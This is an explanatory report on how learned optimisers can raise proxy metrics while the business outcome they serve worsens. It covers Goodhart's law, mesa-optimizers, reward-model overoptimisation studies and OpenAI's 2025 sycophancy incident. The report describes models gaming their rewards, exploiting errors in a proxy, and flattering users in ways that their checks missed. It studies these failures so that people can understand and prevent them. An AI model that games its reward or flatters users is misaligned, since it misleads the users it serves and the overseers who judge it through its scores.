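# Proxy metrics and business outcomes: how a learned optimiser can look healthy on its dashboard while the result it was deployed for gets worse

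## What does a learned optimiser maximise, and what does its dashboard show?

A learned optimiser is a system trained to choose actions that raise a score. Examples include a feed that picks the next video, a tool that proposes how much yoghurt a shop should order, and an assistant that completes a programmer's line of code. Companies deploy these systems to improve an outcome, such as a year's profit, the share of customers who stay, or software that works in use. They often call the measure of that outcome the north star metric. Few companies can watch the outcome from day to day, so operators watch proxies, which are quantities that stand in for the outcome because they arrive sooner, cost less to measure or fluctuate less. The dashboard is the set of measures on display. A proxy can improve while the outcome stands still or gets worse, and an operator who sees only the dashboard will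 then mistake a failing deployment for a healthy one.

### Reward, dashboard and outcome

People often say what a system "optimises for" without distinguishing the reward, the dashboard and the outcome. The reward is the number that training increases. It has to be calculated automatically and very many times, so engineers build it from logged data. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes large internet platforms as mostly training their recommenders on measures of engagement such as click-through rate and watch time. The dashboard is for people to read, and it may show figures that were not used in training, such as complaints or hours saved.

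The blog post *Optimizing things* uses a film recommender to show how a model's training objective, its team's metrics and its owners' goal can differ. Training reduces the squared error between predicted and actual star ratings. The team judges a launch by daily active users, or by how many users come back on the second day, while the owners want a more valuable company. The post imagines a new model that predicts ratings more accurately but lowers the user metrics when it launches. It also warns that a change could improve retention on day two and harm it in month two. Both cases are thought experiments. An operator would see the first problem on the dashboard within days, but the dashboard would still look healthy in the second case because the metrics it displays would no longer track the outcome the owners want.

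### An invented example: stock orders

The following case and its figures are invented. A supermarket chain employs planners who decide how much of each product its shops order. A new learned system recommends the orders, and a planner accepts or changes each one. In training, engineers rewarded the system for sales in the four weeks after an order, less the cost of storage.

The dashboard shows the acceptance rate, which is the share of displayed recommendations that planners accept, and planning hours. The acceptance rate rose from 70% under the old tool to 85% in the first month, or from 700 to 850 of the 1,000 recommendations shown each week. Planning hours fell by 30%, from 200 to 140 a week.

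The chain bought the system to improve its annual margin, net of lost sales (sales missed because a shelf was empty) and write-offs (goods it threw away or cleared at a loss). Acceptance and hours measure what planners did, not what customers bought or what the chain threw away. The reward is closer to that margin, but it leaves out anything that happens after four weeks. If the chain receives garden chairs in June and writes them off in October, the reward includes their storage cost but not the write-off. If training had taught the system to favour large orders of seasonal goods for this reason, that would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that its designers did not intend and that does not serve the outcome.

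### Two other meanings of "learned optimiser"

Machine-learning researchers also use "learned optimiser" for a neural network that replaces a hand-written training algorithm. Training normally adjusts a model's parameters by a fixed rule that people designed, such as Adam, but here the rule is itself learned through training. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026) credits Andrychowicz and colleagues with an early version in 2016, which beat hand-designed methods on the tasks it had trained for. *Celo2* (2026) reports that practical adoption has stayed limited, and presents a rule that took only 4.5 GPU hours to train and still worked on a language model of more than a billion parameters. Such a tool helps to build models. It does not advise a planner or try to improve a business's margin, so this report does not consider it further.

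The mesa-optimizer is closer to the subject. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer by this definition, which depends on internal structure rather than behaviour, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks are like the bottle cap, but training might sometimes produce a network that does search. In that case, the training process is called the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. The network is called the mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion that guides its search is the mesa-objective.

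Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Because training selects networks by their output, the two objectives "only have to agree on the training data", as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts it. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy case, an agent earns reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Their example of a proxy is a cleaning robot whose internal objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well in training, but in deployment it may vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

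Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two places where such a system can go wrong. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and inner alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The supermarket's four-week reward, which leaves out October's write-offs, is an outer gap. It can cost the chain money even if the system follows its reward exactly and contains no internal search. Most of the ways a dashboard can look healthy while the year's margin falls do not require a mesa-optimiser. The inner gap is much less well documented. The 2019 paper is a theoretical argument and reports no deployed case. Researchers have since looked inside small trained networks, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism by which a network plans when playing the puzzle game Sokoban. Evidence that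 a network plans a puzzle's solution does not show that it pursues an objective different from the reward, and whether monitoring could expose such an objective in a commercial product is a separate question.

### Why companies use proxies at all

Business outcomes are slow to measure. Schultzberg explains in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that the goal at the music service Spotify is often long-term retention, but that a team could run a dozen experiments on a faster metric in the time it takes to measure retention once. Teams there so look for early signs that a user intends to come back, such as "liking" a song.

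Outcomes are also noisy. According to *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025), teams at large technology companies usually test an idea on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks before a launch review decides whether to release it to everyone. In such a short test, the north star metric often moves too little to distinguish an effect from chance. Its early movement can also be misleading, because novelty wears off and both the users and the system keep learning.

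The supermarket shows how large the difference in noise can be. A common rule of thumb sets the size of each group at 16 times the variance of the measure, divided by the square of the effect to be detected. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

- For acceptance, the variance at 70% is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the effect is 0.15, so each group needs about 150 recommendations. The chain collects that many in a couple of days.
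- For margin, suppose that shops' yearly margins have a standard deviation of 20% of the average and that the system changes margin by 1%. Each group then needs 16 × 0.20² / 0.01² = 6,400 shops.

Adjusting for each shop's past margin would lower the second number, but a chain with a few hundred shops would probably still struggle. A year's margin also depends on things that have little to do with who accepted which order, such as a wet summer, a supplier's price rise or a rival opening across the road.

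Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system and found that the metrics that detected effects most readily tended to agree least with the long-term north star metric. The north star's own short-term value was the least sensitive metric and the best correlated. They defined the "long-term" value as an average over the last seven days of an experiment, so even the good correlations are little evidence about a year's result. By combining metrics, though, they found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction. A proxy is a surrogate when someone has made a statistical case of this kind that changes in it predict changes in the outcome. Many writers in industry use "proxy" and "surrogate" interchangeably, which blurs the difference between a measure that someone has checked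 and one that merely seemed sensible.

### Tests, guardrails and windows

An A/B test randomly assigns users or other units to two versions and compares the results. The supermarket could randomly choose half its shops to get the new system and leave the rest with the old tool. Random assignment would spread the effects of wet summers and new rivals roughly evenly across both halves, so a difference too large to be luck would come from the system. The invented dashboard instead compares one month with an earlier period. If that month was a quiet January, planning hours would have dropped even without the new system.

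Companies seldom base a launch decision on one metric. Besides success metrics, which a change is supposed to improve, they track guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen beyond a set limit. Schultzberg describes Spotify as basing its decisions on the full set of metrics. The supermarket might reject any change that raises the share of empty shelves by more than half a percentage point. A guardrail can protect against a harm only if somebody thought to list it and it shows up in time to affect the decision.

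"In time" here means within the measurement window, the period after a change during which analysts count its effects. If the supermarket's window is four weeks, it closes long before October. Randomisation doesn't solve this problem. A well-run four-week A/B test reliably measures effects within those four weeks, but the garden chairs will still be on the shelves when it ends. Some companies therefore keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays off the new system after launch, so that analysts can measure long-run effects by comparing the groups.

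### Goodhart's law

The general warning about such measures is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

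The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities. It is stronger than Goodhart's original, which described a tendency, and it does not prove that every proxy fails once somebody acts on it.

In the monetary case, people changed their behaviour because a target existed. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) apply that idea to machine learning in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, which analyses a model trained on clean data and then used on people who alter, at some cost, the information it receives about them. A learned optimiser can have the same problem even when nobody is gaming the measure, because it picks the actions with the highest score, and some actions score high because the measure overrates them.

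### Smaller gain, no gain, loss

When a proxy "breaks", the outcome may improve less than expected, stay the same or get worse. Suppose the supermarket would have earned a margin of €100 million this year with the old tool, and its analysts expected €104 million with the new system, based on how margin used to rise with acceptance. Suppose also that acceptance is 85% with the new system, whatever the margin turns out to be. If the margin is €101 million, the system helped, but less than expected. If it is €100 million, the system made no difference, and if it is €97 million, the system did harm.

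The right comparison is with the same year without the system. If last year's margin was €105 million and this year's would have been €100 million without the system, a result of €101 million looks like a loss in the accounts but is a small gain. The three cases also call for different decisions. The purchasing department can judge whether a gain of €1 million covers the licence fee, but a system that reduces the chain's margin by €3 million a year should be removed even if it is free.

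Similarly, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the measure loses its correlation with the goal but the goal keeps rising. Which form applies depends largely on how often the measure is very far wrong. These forms match the supermarket's three cases only roughly, because the theory describes what happens as pressure on the measure grows without limit, while a company compares results with and without one system. Under the weak form, the goal may rise for a while before it levels off, which a company would record as a smaller gain. Under the strong form, the goal may already be falling with each further push but still be above where it started.

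Accounts from practice need the same care. Schultzberg reports seeing teams work on changes that raised a proxy by 20%, after which the north star metric "barely moved". This account comes without published data and describes little or no gain rather than a decline. Schultzberg also suggests that retention could fall if users return to a library full of songs that a pulsing button had prompted them to like, but does not present this as a measured result.

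## How can a proxy rise while the outcome falls?

Chance errors in measurement alone can explain why a proxy rises by 20% while the north star metric barely moves, but they rarely explain a fall. The outcome usually gets worse because raising the proxy harms something that the proxy leaves out, or because the change hurts people whose losses don't show up in the average. Very strong optimisation is another risk, because it favours the actions that the proxy overrates most.

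### Noise

Suppose that a team tests many changes to its system and measures the effect of each one with some error:

proxy = outcome + noise

"Outcome" here means the true effect of a change, and "proxy" means its measured effect. Assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that the noise does too and has nothing to do with them. A change with a large measured effect is then probably better than average, but it probably had a lucky measurement as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the part of the gain that is real. In this simple case it reads:

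expected outcome = measured gain × variance of outcome ÷ (variance of outcome + variance of noise)

If the noise and the true effects have equal variance, a change the team picked for a measured gain of 4 delivers a true gain of 2 on average. If the noise has three times the variance of the true effects, the average true gain is 1. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They consider it unavoidable because anyone who selects on an inexact measure selects partly for its error.

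On average, the result is still a gain, though a smaller one. Individual changes can do harm. If the true effects and the noise both have a standard deviation of 2, about 8% of the changes that measure 4 make the outcome worse. But the team still does best on average by picking the highest scores, and the blog post *Constructing Goodhart* concludes that unrelated noise of roughly constant size produces no Goodhart effect without much stronger assumptions. A better change is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold the team sets, so the changes that pass are, on average, at least as good as the whole pool.

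This argument holds only if the typical idea in the pool is not harmful. If the typical idea has a true effect of −1 instead of zero, a measured gain of 4 corresponds to a true gain of 1.5. The argument also fails if the size of the noise depends on the true effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) sketches a case in which the measurement is right on average at every level of the true effect, but has large errors only for middling effects. Nearly all the very highest scores then come from changes with middling effects, and a stricter threshold stops helping.

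### What the proxy leaves out

Now suppose the team measures its proxy perfectly, but the proxy covers only part of what matters. The team has ten hours a week. It spends *a* hours on work the dashboard measures and *b* hours on unmeasured work, so *a* + *b* = 10. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and the outcome is √*a* + √*b*.

| Measured effort *a* (the proxy) | Unmeasured effort *b* | Outcome |
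|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy improves in every row. The outcome improves until *a* reaches 5, returns to its starting level at 8, and ends 25% below it. The first hour that the team moves raises the outcome by 0.14, while the last lowers it by 0.84. Between 5 and 8, each further increase in *a* does harm, but the outcome is still above its starting level. From an evaluation at *a* = 7, for example, where the outcome is 4.38, the team would correctly learn that the programme had helped, but might wrongly conclude that it should continue.

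Much depends on the starting point. A team that already splits its time evenly loses from the first hour it moves. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real systems start from a point where nobody can improve one measure without making another worse, rather than from the best possible point. Every row of the table is a point of this kind. The post uses the old story of Soviet nail factories judged by the number of nails they made. If a factory's mould makes absurdly large nails, a smaller mould improves both the number and the usefulness of the nails. Such changes have no downside, so people make them quickly. The remaining changes are trade-offs, in which more nails mean smaller or weaker nails. Raising the count further may still help for a while if the factory makes too few nails, but eventually the factory produces huge numbers of useless ones.

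The discussion under the post includes a shorter example that also shows why a team would trust the proxy at first. Let the outcome be *x* + *y*, let *x* be the proxy, and let *x*² + *y*² be at most 2. From *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1, the team can raise *x* to 1 without changing *y*, and the outcome rises from 1.5 to 2. Up to this point *x* is an excellent proxy. Raising *x* further requires lowering *y*, and the outcome falls. When *x* reaches its maximum of about 1.41, *y* is 0 and the outcome is also about 1.41, lower than at the start.

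Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is always better off with more of any of them, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a machine a proxy that refers to only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising the proxy as far as it can. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still in it could have raised the proxy.

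The main theorem gives two conditions that together make this a disaster. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are enough for this if the attributes' contributions to welfare and the resources they require simply add up, and the resources needed to increase an attribute never fall close to zero. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the machine will end up at or below any given level of welfare, however low, if the floor of the omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy that leaves something out, regardless of the algorithm. Without the first condition, the result is not guaranteed, because for some proxy the machine can keep optimising without limit while welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

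The loss in the ten-hour example is limited because unmeasured effort cannot fall below zero. Many business losses are limited in a similar way. For instance, a supermarket cannot write off more stock than it ordered. However, lawsuits or a ruined reputation could cost more than the product ever earned.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a welfare of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can fall to zero, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each included attribute and a welfare of 14.1. In their simulation, welfare first rises, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.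 The example uses formulas chosen for illustration and contains no data from a real platform.

The theorem describes what happens when a machine pushes a fixed proxy to its limit. It doesn't establish when the decline begins, and a company that releases one new version and then stops may never reach it. The same paper shows why early gains can be real. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most, and the machine lowers other attributes only to raise the proxy, a small enough improvement in the proxy always improves welfare too. The proof covers only a region near the starting point, and beyond that region the designers have to choose a new proxy or stop.

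### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can also mislead when nobody optimises it hard. Imagine that a music service with 1,000 users adds a pulsing button that prompts them to "like" songs. The button gets 200 users to like songs when they otherwise wouldn't have, but their spending doesn't change. Another 100 users would have liked songs without the button, but it irritates them, so they stop liking songs, lose interest in the service and each spend €10 less over the year. The remaining 700 behave as before.

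The number of users who like songs rises by 200 − 100 = 100, while revenue falls by 100 × €10 = €1,000. The whole loss comes from the 100 users who stopped liking songs. The 200 who started bring in as much revenue as before, so liking songs did not cause the loss.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A change raises the proxy, and a higher proxy never lowers the outcome for anyone, yet the change lowers the outcome. The paradox is hard to spot because each piece of the analysis can be correct. A randomised test would show correctly that the button increases likes, and past data might show, also correctly, that users who like songs spend €10 more than others. An analyst who multiplied the two would forecast a gain of 100 × €10 = €1,000, when the button actually causes a loss of €1,000. The forecast is wrong because the button increases likes among users whose spending doesn't depend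 on liking songs and reduces them among users whose spending does.

The same totals can also arise if the button leads 100 more people to like songs but makes the app slightly slower, so that each of the 1,000 users spends €1 less. The slowdown then reduces spending directly, not through likes, so no study of how likes relate to spending would find the harm.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a closely related problem, which they call causal Goodhart. A proxy and a goal may move together only because of how both normally arise, and an intervention can break that link. In their simplest example, a teacher changes the marks in the grade book, which raises the measure without improving what pupils have learned. In a less obvious example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may then both rise, but one test becomes a poorer guide to the other because pupils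 now differ less in the skill that linked them. Gao and colleagues describe a version for language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a measure of quality may come to reward length, and a system trained on that measure will write longer answers that are no more informative.

The service could detect the first version of the button example by comparing the right groups, such as new and long-standing users, but it would have to know in advance which groups to compare. One purpose of the statistical conditions for a valid surrogate is to rule out the paradox in general. The arithmetic proves that the paradox is possible but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in commercial products.

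### Extreme values and heavy tails

Analysts learn how a proxy relates to the outcome under ordinary conditions, and optimisation then moves the system into unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures extremal Goodhart. Sometimes the analysts' model was too simple, such as a straight line fitted to one end of a curve. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the invented supermarket, margin might have risen with acceptance rates between 60% and 75%, because planners accepted good recommendations and corrected bad ones. An acceptance rate of 98% could mean the planners had stopped checking.

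People can produce such extremes deliberately, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as a separate type, adversarial Goodhart. If the chain paid planners a bonus for acceptance, some would accept everything. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them.

The harm from extreme selection depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate changes whose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1. It measures 990 of them exactly. For the other ten, which are on average no better or worse than the rest, a fault in the tracking software adds 50 to the score.

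- If the company adopts the 200 changes with the highest scores, their true effects average about 1.35.
- If it is stricter and adopts only the top 50, the average is about 1.7.
- If it adopts only the top ten, it gets exactly the ten faulty measurements, and the expected average is zero.

As selection becomes stricter, the outcome improves at first and then loses all of that gain. But the measured average rises at every step, and it rises most at the last step.

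Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly, as *x* grows, than any exponential function. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so very large ones almost never happen. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that maximises a score equal to the outcome plus an error. They prove that if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to the outcome, and the outcome has no upper limit, stronger optimisation raises the outcome without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, the score can become arbitrarily high while the outcome is no better than before any optimisation.

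They focus mainly on a safeguard that developers use when they train language models on human feedback. Developers penalise the trained model for moving away from the model they started with, and measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible output. This safeguard fails when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, because the more extreme an error is, the less the system has to change to exploit it. An action that the score overrates by 1,000 raises the average score by 10 if the system takes it 1% of the time. An action overrated by 100,000 has the same effect if the system takes it 0.01% of the time, which leaves 99.99% of its behaviour unchanged.

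Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but in their theorems the outcome returns to its starting level and does not fall below it, so a business would see no gain. They also prove only that such behaviour would score well, not that training would find it. For the outcome to fall below its starting level, large errors must coincide with bad results, as they would if the tracking fault in the example occurred mainly in changes that crash the app. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a strong form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy further does harm, and it requires a connection of this kind.

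To see whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Business measures may well be different, since financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed. A developer can cap the reward so that no single event counts for too much, but a trading system with a capped reward is then penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

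### Experiments on overoptimisation

Language models trained on a learned reward get worse beyond a certain point, even though light-tailed, unrelated error should do no harm. The standard demonstration is the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who used GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, which they called the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

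They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward *R* followed these curves:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

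α describes the initial gain per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly the gain erodes. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 at *d* = 2.5 and falls to zero at *d* = 5. The second curve declines more gently and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The proxy's own score kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so anyone who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

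Gao and colleagues point out that noise alone cannot produce these curves, because with simple noise the gold reward would always rise with the proxy. They attribute the decline mainly to extreme values, meaning answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues add that the errors must depend on quality, perhaps because answers that exploit the proxy have features that lower their true score. They do not settle why this happens, and say that OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the open ones.

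Larger proxy models and more comparisons made the decline milder. A larger language model did not make it worse, as the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The experiment's main weakness is that it treats the gold reward as the truth, when that reward is itself a model of human ratings, and human ratings are a proxy for what people need. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold reward, while a company also faces gaps between ratings and customer satisfaction, and between satisfaction and profit.

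In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this decline occurs. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. This figure is weak evidence about deployed products because it depends on the researchers' choice of worlds and proxies. It also includes any drop from the peak, however small, even if the true reward ended higher than it started.

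Their explanation is geometric. The agent's possible behaviours form a many-sided solid in a space with many dimensions, and the true reward and the proxy each point in some direction within that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a first step from inside the solid along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it slides along the face in whichever direction still improves the proxy, and that direction may lead away from the true reward. Each new face changes the agent's direction again, and the true reward could fall as a result. This is the same trade-off as in the ten-hour example, and it explains why a proxy closer to the true reward fails less often.

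*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the language-model results to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth, so it also compares one model's judgements with another's.

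The most recent follow-up is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They asked how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Write *M* for the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* for the KL divergence that the developers allow. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

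More optimisation helps until *K* reaches roughly log *M*. Beyond that, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, extra data raises this limit slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the maximum gain the data can support by only about 29%.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better in some of the runs with noisy comparisons, so the experiments are stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the square root. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had already written, and did not train a new one. They propose testing human preferences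 and actual training next.

### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, claim that nobody can know in advance at what point further optimisation of a proxy will start to make the outcome worse. Which form of Goodhart's law applies, they argue, depends on how the proxy's errors, measured against the true goal, are distributed. For a general-purpose AI system, the true goal is whatever its developers and users want. Nobody can write that down as a formula, so the distribution of the errors is also unknown. They conclude that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation.

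This is right as a claim about what we can learn from the proxy alone. In the ten-hour example, the measured effort *a* rises from 2 to 10 whether the outcome is √*a* + √*b* or simply *a*. Analysing *a* alone therefore can't distinguish the two outcomes or find the first one's turning point at 5.

The claim is too strong where people have some information about the outcome. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and the curve then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000. Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a safe stopping point if someone supplies a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, though stopping there often gives up much of the achievable gain. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the amount of data. All three methods depend on information the proxy does not contain: gold scores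 from earlier in the process, a trustworthy limit on the error, or a theoretical model of how answers vary in quality. Even Aouad and colleagues found the peaks in their main experiment from the gold scores.

A company is in a better position than the developers Maier and colleagues have in mind, because annual margin net of write-offs is a definite quantity. It is known late and fluctuates a lot, but a company can measure it at several levels of optimisation and estimate where it stops rising. That estimate would be least reliable where the relationship changes abruptly, as it does when an agent in the grid worlds reaches a new face of the solid, because data from before the change would show little or no sign of it.

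## What hides the loss from the people watching the dashboard?

A company can look for the point where its outcome stops rising only if somebody suspects a problem. In five documented cases, the people in charge had a problem that their good numbers did not reveal. Only two of these cases, OpenAI's chatbot and an unnamed company's ranking system, involve a learned optimiser in the full sense. The other three involve a software bug, an advertising budget and a risk score, but each left a gap in monitoring that could hide a learned optimiser's failures just as well.

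### Training and checking on the same signal

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed its checks.

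OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company calls this an early assessment and does not report how much each change contributed.

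Before a launch, OpenAI also runs a small A/B test that measures thumbs ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and how much they use the product. Users' approval was therefore both a reward in training and a sign of success in the test.

Suppose a user's rating equals the quality of an answer plus its flattery, and an update lowers quality by 1 point but adds 3 points of flattery. Ratings rise by 2 points, so the update looks like an improvement both in training and in an A/B test that uses ratings. Adding a million users to the test would make the estimate more precise, but the test would still measure ratings rather than quality. Random assignment can't remove an error that is present in everyone's ratings. Similarly, a company learns little by checking a coding assistant with the same tests that the assistant learned to exploit.

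*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. The standout was a version called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

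Daily return was not an independent check on thumbs-up ratings, since people may also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. The A/B test was itself a round of optimisation. Picking the best of several versions by users' reactions resembles best-of-*n* sampling, with whole models in place of single answers, and it can favour flattery even if no reward signal does. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes an imagined scenario in which companies constantly try new model versions and system prompts on some users and release only those that do well on retention.

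Some of the staff who talk to each new model before launch told OpenAI that this one "felt" slightly off. According to the post-mortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and that OpenAI gave more weight to the good measurements than to the testers' doubts.

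Users exposed the problem almost at once by complaining in public about absurd praise. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and it restored an earlier version over the following day or so. But that earlier version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so its result doesn't show any flattery that the two share.

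The size of the harm is unclear. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither of the company's statements gives a long-term measurement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but those cases are not confined to the few days when HH was live, so they can't be used to estimate this update's effect. The episode is good evidence that training and checking can share an error, but not that OpenAI's revenue or retention fell.

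The preference for flattery extends beyond one product. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports on a Stanford study of 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, published in *Science* in March 2026. On personal dilemmas, the models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they themselves were right.

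After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It later retired GPT-4o, and OpenAI says sycophancy fell by more than two-thirds with GPT-5, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The commercial pressure continued, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

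A model made less flattering can also get worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than August's model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI could report these losses because it measured accuracy separately from whether people liked the answers.

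### Numbers that rise because the product got worse

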